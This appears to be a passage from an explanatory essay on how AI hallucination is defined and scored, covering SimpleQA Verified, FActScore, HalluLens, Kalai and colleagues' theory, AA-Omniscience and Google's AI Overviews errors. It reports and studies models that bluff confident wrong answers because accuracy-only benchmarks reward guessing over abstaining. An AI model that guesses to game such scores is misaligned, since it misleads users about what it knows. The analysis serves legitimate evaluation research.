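Half of the removed questions were duplicates or near-duplicates. Few were removed because of bad answer keys, although the researchers also corrected some labels without removing the question. The 145 ambiguous or conflicting questions were about 12% of those left at that stage. This is well above OpenAI's estimate of 3%, but the comparison isn't fair because when Haas and colleagues chose among similar questions, they preferred ones that three leading models had all answered incorrectly. Good models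 will usually appear to fail a question if its answer key is wrong, so this preference would have raised the share of faulty questions before the researchers looked for them.

The final set is better balanced. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, dates make up 22% of the answers, down from 32.8% in the original.

Haas and colleagues also relaxed the grading of numbers. One question asks how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, and the reference answer is 8,282. The old grader marked 8,333 as incorrect, while the new one accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Adding such ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions.

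All these scores are for models without web access. Haas and colleagues report "near perfect performance" when models can search, and they recommend the benchmark only for testing recall without search. The startup Oumi ran the original questions through Google to audit AI Overviews.

### The claim that Gemini 3 "hallucinates 28 percent"

In its coverage of that audit, TechSpot wrote that Google's internal testing shows Gemini 3 "hallucinates 28 percent of the time" when it operates without Google Search. TechSpot did not name the test. The most likely source is the 72.1% accuracy on SimpleQA Verified that Google DeepMind (2025) published for Gemini 3 Pro, which leaves 27.9% of questions without a correct answer. This is an inference, based on the close match between the figures and the fact that both are for the model without search.

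If that is the source, the 28% hallucination rate includes abstentions. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, so the remainder includes every "I don't know". Haas and colleagues' results for three earlier models show how much this can matter.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | 100% minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 44.7% |
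| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 49.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 80.8% |

The calculation apparently used for the press figure would give Claude Opus 4 a "hallucination" rate of 81%, although it answered only 16% of the questions incorrectly. The mistake may be small for Gemini. If Gemini 3 Pro abstains as rarely as Gemini 2.5 Pro did, it gave false answers to about 27% of the questions.

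The phrase "of the time" is more misleading, because the failure rate is not an estimate of how often Gemini is wrong in ordinary use. The questions are obscure, such as one asking for the longitude of Lilongwe in decimal format, and were chosen partly because other models failed them.

### Checking every claim in a long answer

An AI answer about lawn care might contain a dozen claims, and Wei and colleagues leave open whether a model that does well on short questions will also do well in longer text. Later evidence suggests that it may not. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models the same factual questions, once alone and once as part of a more complex request. A model might give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked for it, but fail to give it when writing about his life. Accuracy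 also depended on a fact's position in the answer, and errors tended to follow other errors.

The standard method for long answers goes back to Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They asked models for biographies of 183 people, split each biography into atomic claims, and had annotators check the claims against English Wikipedia. The score for one biography is:

- **FActScore** = atomic claims that Wikipedia supports ÷ all atomic claims in the response

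The model's score is the average over the biographies it writes, so abstentions don't count against it. In 2023, ChatGPT scored 58.3% and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. Those products are long out of date, but the reason for splitting answers into claims still applies. In 40% of ChatGPT's sentences, some claims had support and others did not, so a single verdict on the whole sentence would have been wrong about some of them.

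FActScore measures whether a trusted source supports a claim, which Min and colleagues acknowledge is not quite the same as whether the claim is true. In a sample of 30 Perplexity claims that annotators had marked as unsupported, only 13 were contradicted by a sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven were missing from the page, though a reader would expect to find them there if they were true. One of these was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated money to charity, which may well be true.

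Testing whether a long answer is true therefore also means checking it against a source, but the auditor chooses the source. This improves on checking the answer against its own citations, because a system can't pass by citing a satirical page. The auditor must still decide how to handle true claims that the chosen source omits.

SAFE, a method from 2024, reduced this problem by checking claims against web search results, which cover far more than Wikipedia. Unlike FActScore, it also penalises answers that say very little, by combining precision with recall in a harmonic mean. It measures recall as the number of supported claims divided by a target number *K*, capped at 100%.

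Suppose *K* is 32. An answer with eight claims, all supported, has a precision of 100%, a recall of 25% and a combined score of 40%. An answer with 40 claims, 32 of them supported, has a precision of 80%, a recall of 100% and a combined score of 89%. The longer answer scores more than twice as high despite its eight unsupported claims. This scoring may suit someone researching an essay, but it is a poor fit for advice about medicines.

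A grader that uses web search also shares some weaknesses with the system it is grading. In a data void, where a search finds little reliable information, both may find the same poor page, and the grader will then mark a false statement as true.

### How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google count factual errors

OpenAI now uses this approach on real conversations. Its August *GPT-5.6* (2026) update covers three sets of prompts: ChatGPT conversations that rely heavily on facts, conversations in which users had reported an error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A judge model with web access checks the responses for factual errors, and OpenAI reports both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of responses with at least one error. OpenAI does not state whether the tested models could also search the web.

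GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger of the two models in the update, made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cut errors by more than 60% on the high-stakes questions and by about 30% on the others. The baseline matters a great deal. In its original report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI compared an earlier version of Sol with the standard GPT-5.5 on conversations flagged by users and found that Sol made only "slightly fewer" errors.

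OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers only the flagged conversations. It counts errors per response and also checks whether the new model repeats the mistake the user reported. Astra made "substantially fewer" errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the reported ones. These results may overstate a new model's improvement, because the conversations were selected for older models' failures and not for the new model's.

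According to AIgazine, OpenAI reported errors in 0.8% of claims and at least one major error in 5.8% of responses from the older GPT-5.2 Thinking. The *GPT‑5.2* commentary, citing Mashable, gives the same model an average hallucination rate of 10.9%, and a lower rate when it could browse the web. A company could therefore quote a published rate of 0.8%, 5.8% or 10.9% for the same model.

Anthropic tests memory with closed-book questions. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the company's report, Claude Mythos Preview had no web access or other tools, and its net score was the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers, with a slightly lower net score. Google's measure treats a wrong answer the same as no answer, so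 the same change would have counted as an improvement.

| | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 update | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Google, Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Difficult ChatGPT conversations and high-stakes questions | Factual questions | 1,000 short factual questions |
| What counts | Wrong claims, and responses with any error | Correct minus incorrect answers | Correct answers |
| Web access | Yes for the grader, not stated for the model | None for the model | None for the model |
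| An abstention | Adds no factual error | Scores zero | Lowers the score as much as an error |
| Result | About 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant | Slightly below Mythos 5 | 72.1% correct |

Nobody can rank the three companies from these results. Even in the older SimpleQA figures, the ranking depends on the scoring method. GPT-4o answers more questions correctly than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but if each wrong answer cancels a right one, Claude scores higher, at −7.2 to GPT-4o's −22.6. OpenAI also warns that its rates do not show how often ChatGPT makes errors in normal use, because it chose prompts that were likely to produce errors.

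### The objection from HalluLens

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) object to calling these errors hallucinations. They argue that factuality concerns whether an output is correct about the world, while hallucination concerns whether it is consistent with the model's training data or the prompt. Their examples use a question about the latest Summer Olympics, which were the 2024 Paris Games at the time of writing.

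| Answer | True? | Hallucination, according to Bang and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, from a model whose training data ended in September 2023 | No | No |
| Cape Town, which has never hosted the Games | No | Yes |
| Paris, when the user supplied a document that says Mars and asked what it says | Yes | Yes |

The model that answers "Tokyo" has learned its material correctly, but the material is out of date. Bang and colleagues also consider a model to have learned correctly when it repeats a controversial claim that something in its training data supports. They separate the two properties because the remedies differ. Teaching a model to abstain when it is unsure prevents invented answers but doesn't add knowledge, whereas giving it access to current pages does. Some later papers adopt the distinction, including *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*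 (2026), which also uses the HalluLens tests.

This distinction helps engineers find the cause of an error. They should check the age of the data if the answer is "Tokyo" and the model if it is "Cape Town". But the distinction has serious problems as a definition for auditing search products.

HalluLens does not check answers against training data, because doing so is impractical. For its short-question test, it generates 5,000 questions from Wikipedia pages, assumes that the models were trained on Wikipedia, and marks answers against it. GPT-4o got 45% of the questions it attempted wrong. Llama 3.1 405B got 27% of its attempts wrong but declined to answer 57% of the questions. SimpleQA provides much the same measurements. Another test uses questions about things that do not exist, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, so any details a model gives about the shop are both invented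 and false. The two definitions differ on outdated facts and popular falsehoods, which can match the training data but be false about the world. These tests do little to examine such cases.

The standard is also very lenient. Bang and colleagues do not count a statement as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, and that data includes jokes, conspiracy theories and quite possibly the satirical advice to eat rocks. If it does include that advice, a model that repeated it from memory would not be hallucinating by this standard, even though the advice is bad.

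Outdated training is a weak excuse for a false answer from an AI answer system, because the system can search. If it answers "Tokyo" in 2026, it did not search, found an old page or did not use a newer one. An auditor can record which of these happened and still count the answer as false.

### Disputed and changing facts

Tests of truth are most reliable on questions where people already agree on the answer. SimpleQA excludes facts that change or are disputed. FActScore uses biographies partly because they contain fewer debatable statements than other kinds of writing. In the FACTS test of memory, Cheng and colleagues include changing facts only when the question specifies the date, as in "Who was the US president in 1995?" People who use search engines also ask about facts that change, such as who the president is, and facts that may be disputed, such as whether a weedkiller is safe for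 dogs.

Changing facts are the easier problem. The correct answer to the Olympics question will change again in 2028, when Los Angeles hosts the Games, so an auditor needs to record when the system answered and judge the answer by the facts on that date. Otherwise, a grader that searches the web weeks later may mark an answer wrong that was correct when the user read it, or the reverse.

Disputed facts are harder to grade because the most accurate answer may be a description of the dispute. Wei and colleagues found that History.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. Under the SimpleQA Verified instructions, a response that offers several candidates without choosing one counts as "not attempted". An answer that gave both dates and explained that the sources disagree would therefore earn no credit, while one that confidently stated the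 date in the answer key would be marked correct. Haas and colleagues avoid this by removing questions with conflicting sources, but an auditor of real searches can't remove the questions that people ask. A fairer grader would need a separate label for disputed claims, and would treat a confident answer to a disputed question as an error even if it matched the key.

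## Hallucination as a guess where the system should abstain

A grader who marks down a confident answer that matches the answer key only by chance is judging the system's decision to answer. Some researchers consider that decision central to hallucination. They say a system hallucinates when it lacks the knowledge to answer, guesses instead of abstaining, and gets the answer wrong.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, presents the best-known version of this view. It defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and compares the models that produce them to students who bluff in an exam. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

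The definition still depends on whether the statement is false, so if the model had guessed the right date by luck, it would not have hallucinated, though its decision to answer would have been just as bad. The explanation of why models make false statements is new, as is the remedy that follows from it.

### Why a base model makes false statements

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to behave as an assistant. Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model will make false statements even if its training text contains no errors. Their proof connects writing a statement with the apparently easier task of telling valid statements from invalid ones.

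Suppose V is the set of valid statements and E is the set of plausible errors. The researchers imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the source of the training text and half are errors picked at random from E. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, the statement counts as "valid", and otherwise as "invalid". The model's error rate when it writes is then tied to its error rate on the test:

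**err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ**

- err is the probability that the model writes an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test items it misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to errors, which is small when a question has one right answer and many wrong ones.
- δ measures poor calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the probability those statements have in the training distribution.

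Suppose a model has no information about certain people's birthdays and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as invalid, including the correct ones. Valid dates make up half the test, so err_iiv is 50%. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model actually names a wrong date 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

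A model that always replied "I don't know" would never make an error, but its δ would be large, because people who write about birthdays usually give a date. Training on text prediction pushes δ towards zero. A base model therefore makes things up partly because it imitates its training text well, a link that later training can remove. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. The theorem that Cossio reports has the opposite conclusion because it allows only one correct output for each input, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination too.

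Kalai and colleagues then estimate how many unknown facts a base model will face. Einstein's birthday appears many times in training text, but other birthdays appear only once, perhaps in an obituary, and many never appear. An estimator that goes back to Alan Turing approximates the chance that the next item will be new as the share of items in a sample that occur exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

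The number of facts that appear only once in a model's training data matters because it indicates how many facts are missing from that data. This does not mean that models fail on the facts that appear once, which they may well have memorised.

The exact bound is looser than the 20% figure suggests. With *sr* for the share of facts seen once and *N* for the number of training examples, it is:

**err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ**

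Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and the bound holds with at least 99% probability. For birthdays, with *sr* at 20% and perfect calibration, the lower bound is about 18% with 100 million training examples and about 8% with a million. With ten thousand, it is negative, so it rules out no error rate.

The result also covers only facts that follow no pattern. Models have often invented references, even though titles of books and articles usually appear in many places because authors publicise their work. Kalai and colleagues explain these errors differently, saying that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

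### How right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Later training reduces hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests encourage them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a probability *q* of being right earns *q* points on average, so even guessing someone's birthday, with a one-in-365 chance of being right, scores better on average than abstaining. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives a little credit, but its grading instructions may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains factual errors.

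*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

GPT-5-mini scores lower on accuracy than o4-mini, but o4-mini gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. The researchers then told both models to make their best guess because only correct answers would earn credit. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini. Its first score was lower because it had abstained more often, even though it could answer at least as many questions correctly.

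This is good evidence that accuracy rankings penalize abstaining, but weaker evidence that they are the reason hallucinations persist. OpenAI trained GPT-5-mini to abstain on most of these questions despite the incentive to guess, so developers can evidently train for caution when they want to.

### A penalty that matches a confidence threshold

The proposed remedy is familiar from some school exams, which deduct points for wrong answers. An evaluator picks a confidence threshold *t* and states the scoring in the question itself. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If an answer has a probability *q* of being right, its expected score is:

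**q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)**

Answering is better than abstaining only if this expected score is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *q*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *q*)*t*. Both sides contain −*qt*, which cancels, leaving *q* > *t*. To maximize its expected score, a system should therefore answer when its confidence is above the threshold and abstain when it is below.

At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints it as 2, but its own formula gives 3, and the 2026 version uses 3.)

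| Probability that the answer is right | Expected score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 | Answer |
| 75% | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | Either |
| 70% | 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 | Abstain |

The right threshold depends on the harm a mistake would do. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym with a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. A search product might reasonably guess the best mowing height for a lawn but need far more confidence before it calls a weedkiller safe for dogs. Search users almost never state a threshold, as the researchers concede, so the search company has to choose one for them.

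To see how the scoring affects a developer's choices, the researchers tried a simple way to cut hallucinations. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice, compares its two answers, and abstains if they disagree. The published scores imply these results when the questions did not mention any scoring rule:

| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
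| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The method lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated how answers would be scored, and the models used a version of the check suited to that scoring, the method improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero.

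The models also abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than a program would have scored by replying "I don't know" to every question.

### What AA-Omniscience calls a hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers, runs the most prominent benchmark that penalises guessing. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without search or other tools. Their instructions are to answer only if they are confident, because it is better to abstain than to be wrong, but the instructions set no confidence threshold.

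A judge model sorts the responses into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, and the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain is "not attempted". Artificial Analysis then reports three measures:

- **Accuracy** = correct answers ÷ all questions
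- **Net score** = 100 × (correct answers − incorrect answers) ÷ all questions
- **Hallucination rate** = incorrect answers ÷ all questions not answered correctly

The net score is the Kalai rule with a threshold of 50% and a penalty of 1. The hallucination rate is quite different from most figures with that name because its calculation excludes correct answers. Three hypothetical systems, each given 100 questions, show the effect.

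| System | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 0 | 80 | 100% |
| B | 10 | 20 | 70 | −10 | 22% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

The hallucination rate measures only how often a system gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. System A has a rate of 100%, although nine in ten of its answers are right, because it guessed on every question it could not answer. System B is wrong twice as often as it is right but has a rate of 22%.

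The autumn 2026 results use this narrow definition. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). It reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

The accuracy limits in the next table are inferred from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the benchmark's current leaderboard. Claude Fable 5.2 holds the top three places at different effort settings, and the third-place entry has an accuracy of 77% and a net score of 64. Other models must be at or below those figures. For example, if Gemini 4 Argon had answered more than about 66% of the questions correctly, its 4% hallucination rate would have given it a net score above 64.

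| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate | Accuracy | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% | At most 77% | At least 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | About 57% | 79% | About 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% | At most 76% | At least 12% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% | At most 68% | 3% to 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% | At most 66% | 1% to 4% |

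Fable 5.2 guesses wrongly on more than half of the questions it can't answer, but it still has the best net score of any model because it can answer most questions. The Gemini models guess much less, but they can also answer fewer questions. The effort setting also affects how often a model guesses wrongly, and Gemini 4 Carbon's rate drops from 11% to 4% at medium effort.

Which model is best depends on the penalty for wrong answers. With a 3-point penalty for each, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 3 × 12 = 43. Argon would beat Fable 5.2 if it answered more than about 49% of the questions correctly. The comparison is rough, because nobody told the models about the penalty, and they might have guessed less if told.

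Unlike the net score, the hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model has 79 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 abstentions, much like Fable 5.2. If it learns the answer to one of the nine questions it had declined, its hallucination rate rises from 12/21 (57%) to 12/20 (60%). According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy makes up 10% of the company's overall Intelligence Index and the hallucination rate, subtracted from one, makes up 5%. With those weights, learning the answer would slightly lower the two measures' combined contribution to the model's index score, from 10.04 points to 10.00.

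### Guesses that do not sound like guesses

A guess does less harm if the reader can tell that it is one. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the wording of an answer warns the reader. They took 142 factual questions and wrote a second version of each with a key detail missing. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo was a chief of became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, answered both versions from memory. Two raters then judged whether each answer was right and whether it contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might".

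Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), so hedging gives readers some information about accuracy. But the error rate among unhedged answers was still too high for readers to rely on the absence of a hedge.

For the 75.3% figure, Sadi and colleagues count the raters' middle category as unhedged, though it included answers with words like "likely" and "generally" as well as plain statements. Only 2.1% of the wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely". The models were also told to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged caveats.

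When a question was missing its key detail, the models asked for it or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. They answered the rest of the time, but noted the gap or stated their interpretation of the question in only 27 of those 471 answers. Wrong answers to the incomplete questions were hedged about as often as wrong answers to the complete ones (27.3% and 22.3%, a difference that chance could explain).

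| | Complete question | Detail missing |
|---|---|---|
| Right, share of all prompts | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong, share of all prompts | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Wrong, share of the answers given | 39.1% | 52.0% |
| Wrong, share of prompts not answered correctly | 96% | 51% |

The last row applies the AA-Omniscience formula to these results. By that measure, the models hallucinated about half as often when the question was incomplete, because they abstained more. But the error rate among the answers they did give rose by 13 points, and this is the figure someone needs when deciding whether to believe an answer.

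Fourteen of the questions were faulty because they referred to multiple-choice options that the models could not see. Without those questions, the error rate among answers still rose, from 34.1% to 48.8%. Both raters had also marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers. Sadi and colleagues checked the labels against their own rules and relabelled 247 replies as abstentions. The raters' agreement score for correctness did not reveal the mistake because they had agreed closely about which answers were right.

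Sadi and colleagues note that Kalai and colleagues' theory predicts this kind of guessing. But their own experiment does not test why the models guess, and it did not use proprietary models or search.

### Whether abstention only hides missing knowledge

A system can lower its hallucination rate by saying "I don't know" more often, without learning anything. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, at 1%. It has roughly a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and would be a poor choice for answering questions about law or medicine. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that in the original results, a program that abstained from every question would have come fourth out of 36 even on the net score, because only three models scored above zero.

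Abstention can also withhold knowledge the system has. When Gemini 3 Pro compared its two answers in Kalai and colleagues' experiment, abstaining removed 19 wrong answers per hundred questions but also 10 right ones. That is worthwhile only if the harm of a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a right one. GPT-5 did better, avoiding 30 wrong answers and losing 7 right ones.

Defenders of abstention can reply that "I don't know" is useful information. If a dog owner asks whether a weedkiller is safe for dogs and gets that answer, they can read the label or call a vet. A guess of "yes" would give them no reason to check. The defenders seem clearly right, at least where mistakes can do serious harm and a better source is available.

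The objection holds against the hallucination rate used alone, since a system can bring that rate down to zero by never answering. It is much weaker against penalty scoring, which gives no points for an abstention and a full point for a right answer, so a model that knows more can always score higher. The objection is a reason to publish the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together, since any of the other measures can be calculated from them.

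### Abstention when the system can search

AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA Verified test recall, so a model that can't recall an answer can only guess or abstain. An AI answer system can also search. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, abstaining scores 0, and the system is 60% confident that a weedkiller is safe for dogs. Answering from memory has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, so abstaining is better than guessing. If a search finds the manufacturer's safety sheet and raises the probability of a right answer to 90%, the expected score becomes 0.9 − 0.1 × 3, or +0.6, so the system should search before it abstains.

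Detecting gaps in its knowledge is therefore useful to a searching system mainly because it shows when to search. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models such as Claude 4.5 Haiku may be suited to searching. It answered only 16% of the original questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%, so it usually detected when it would need to look something up. They also note that a model needs some knowledge to search well, for instance to interpret an acronym in the question.

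A system that can search still needs to abstain sometimes. Some questions, such as when a private person was born, have no published answer, and Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing whenever a search doesn't yield a confident answer. Other questions are missing a detail that only the user can supply. In their example, a user asks about phones and means landlines, but the model answers about cellphones. Searching the web can't reveal which kind the user meant, so the system should ask.

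The threshold rule depends on the system's confidence, but retrieval can raise confidence without making the answer more likely to be true. In a data void, the only page about a weedkiller may be an advertisement that calls it harmless to pets. A system that trusts the page might go from 60% to 95% sure and, following the rule, give a false answer. A penalty for wrong answers would discourage this only if the system also learned to doubt the page, and tests of recall can't measure whether it has.

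A search system can abstain on part of an answer. If it is sure about mowing height but unsure about corn gluten meal, it can give advice on the first and either leave out the second or say that it found no good evidence. Kalai and colleagues count a long response as an error if it contains any falsehood, so leaving out one doubtful claim can keep the whole answer from being marked wrong. But they sort responses into correct, incorrect and abstaining, with no category for answers that partly abstain, and they acknowledge that hedged answers don't fit well.

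For AI Overviews, abstention usually means that no summary appears. The user still gets the ordinary search results, which leaves them better off than a chatbot whose only reply is "I don't know" would. Google therefore has a reason to set a high confidence threshold for showing a summary. But the AA-Omniscience formula is almost unusable for an outside auditor, because a missing summary may mean either that the system had low confidence or that Google saw no need for one.

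Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 queries and gets 137 AI Overviews, close to the share Xu and colleagues found. Of these, 123 are right and 14 are wrong. If the 863 queries without a summary count as abstentions, the hallucination rate is 14 ÷ (14 + 863), or 1.6%. If they don't count, it is 14 ÷ 14, or 100%. The share of displayed summaries that are wrong is 10% in both cases.

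## Google's account of errors as misreadings, information gaps and edge cases

In May 2024, soon after AI Overviews reached everyone in the United States, people shared screenshots of bad answers, including advice to eat rocks and to put glue on pizza. Google replied in a post that its summaries "generally don't 'hallucinate' or make things up" the way other products built on language models might. It said most of their errors came from misreading queries, misreading web pages or a lack of good information on the web.

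### The explanation and the fixes

Google connected the model behind AI Overviews to its search ranking systems and designed it to show only information that top web results support. If the design works, the model will rarely invent facts, and most false answers will come from searching for the wrong thing or relying on a bad page, which have both been problems in ordinary search for years. Google reports that in its tests AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the web page extracts shown above some results, but its post gives no figure for either.

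Google also argued that the screenshots were a poor sample. It had tested the product on typical queries before launch, but millions of people then tried new ones, some apparently meant to produce errors. Other screenshots were fake, including supposed answers about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant. Fortune (2024) quoted a spokesperson who described the real examples as "generally very uncommon queries". The post's best-known figure, less than one in 7 million queries, measures harmful or obscene content, not false answers.

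The strength of this explanation is that it tells engineers what to repair. If a model has accurately copied a joke, training it to copy more accurately won't help. Google made more than a dozen technical changes and listed these:

- It improved its detection of nonsensical queries that should not get an AI Overview, and limited the use of satire and humour.
- It limited the use of forum posts and other user-generated content that could give misleading advice.
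- It restricted AI Overviews for queries where they had not proved very helpful.
- It refined the rules for when health queries get an AI Overview. It already aimed to keep AI Overviews off hard news.

All the listed changes control when the system answers or which pages it uses, which fits Google's explanation of the errors. According to Fortune, the content marketing company BrightEdge estimated that the share of searches with an AI Overview fell from 84% to 15%, but Google disputed the data.

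### Rocks and glue

Practically nobody had asked Google "How many rocks should I eat?" before the screenshots spread, and few serious pages discuss it. Google called this a data void. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term in 2018, and *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) applies it to search terms for which the relevant data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". 9to5Google noted that one of the few pages on eating rocks was an article from the satirical newspaper The Onion. A company that makes geological software had republished the article on its website. Google said the AI Overview "faithfully linked" to that site.

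The glue advice answered a question about getting cheese to stick to pizza, and it came from a joke on the forum site Reddit. Google blamed "sarcastic or troll-y content" from forums.

Both pieces of advice are false, but it is harder to decide whether the pages support them. An auditor who compares the wording of the answer with that of the page will find the claim there and mark it as supported. But The Onion was not recommending rocks as food, so if the satire is taken into account, the model misread the page and the page does not support the advice. Google's explanation is compatible with both readings, because Google describes the rock answer as the result of a data void and also of a weakness in interpreting satire.

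The choice between them affects the fix. If the page was the problem, Google should keep it out of the results it gives the model. If the reading was the problem, the model has to be able to recognise jokes, or it will misread the next satirical page it is given. The model may also lack the clues a human reader would use. Google's documentation of November 2026, which Schwartz quotes, says the model is given snippets from the ranked pages as a basis for the overview, and a snippet could easily leave out whatever marks an article as satire. The 2024 post does not mention snippets, so this is only a possible cause of the original mistake.

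Google's explanation fits the advice to put glue on pizza less well. Home cooks do have trouble with cheese sliding off, and the web is full of pizza recipes, so neither a strange query nor a data void explains the answer. The system used a joke from a forum even though good pages were available. Google responded that forums are often a great source of first-hand information. That is true, but it means the glue advice came from a preference for forums that Google considered sensible in general.

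### Misreadings under the older definition

Google contrasts hallucinating with misinterpreting a web page. In summarisation research, however, a summary that distorts its source contains an intrinsic hallucination, as both Maynez and colleagues and, later, Ji and colleagues define the term. Google acknowledges in its post that AI Overviews misinterpreted the language of web pages "in a small number of cases" and gave inaccurate information as a result, which is hallucination under both definitions. Bang and colleagues also include answers that are inconsistent with the user's prompt, so misreading a query can count too.

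Google can fairly reply that it qualified its claim and that most people take "hallucinate" to mean inventing facts. On that reading, the claim covers only fabrication, and a system that never fabricated anything could still misread half its sources. Similarly, LexisNexis's links could work and still lead to cases that did not support the answer.

Google has also used "hallucination" in other ways. SAN's *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts* reports that Google defines a hallucination as an incorrect or misleading result from a model, which would cover the answers about both rocks and glue. The article also describes a Super Bowl campaign in which Google's chatbot Gemini helped a Wisconsin cheesemonger write a product description and wrote that Gouda accounts for 50 to 60 percent of the world's cheese consumption. When the travel blogger Nate Hake pointed out that this was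 false, a Google executive replied that it was not technically a hallucination because "Gemini is grounded in the web" and several sites repeat the figure.

Finding a site afterwards that makes the same claim is a much weaker test than checking an answer against its cited pages. It does not show that the system used that site. It also doesn't help a reader who had no link to follow, and Hake had complained that Gemini gave no source. With enough websites to search, somebody could excuse many false statements this way.

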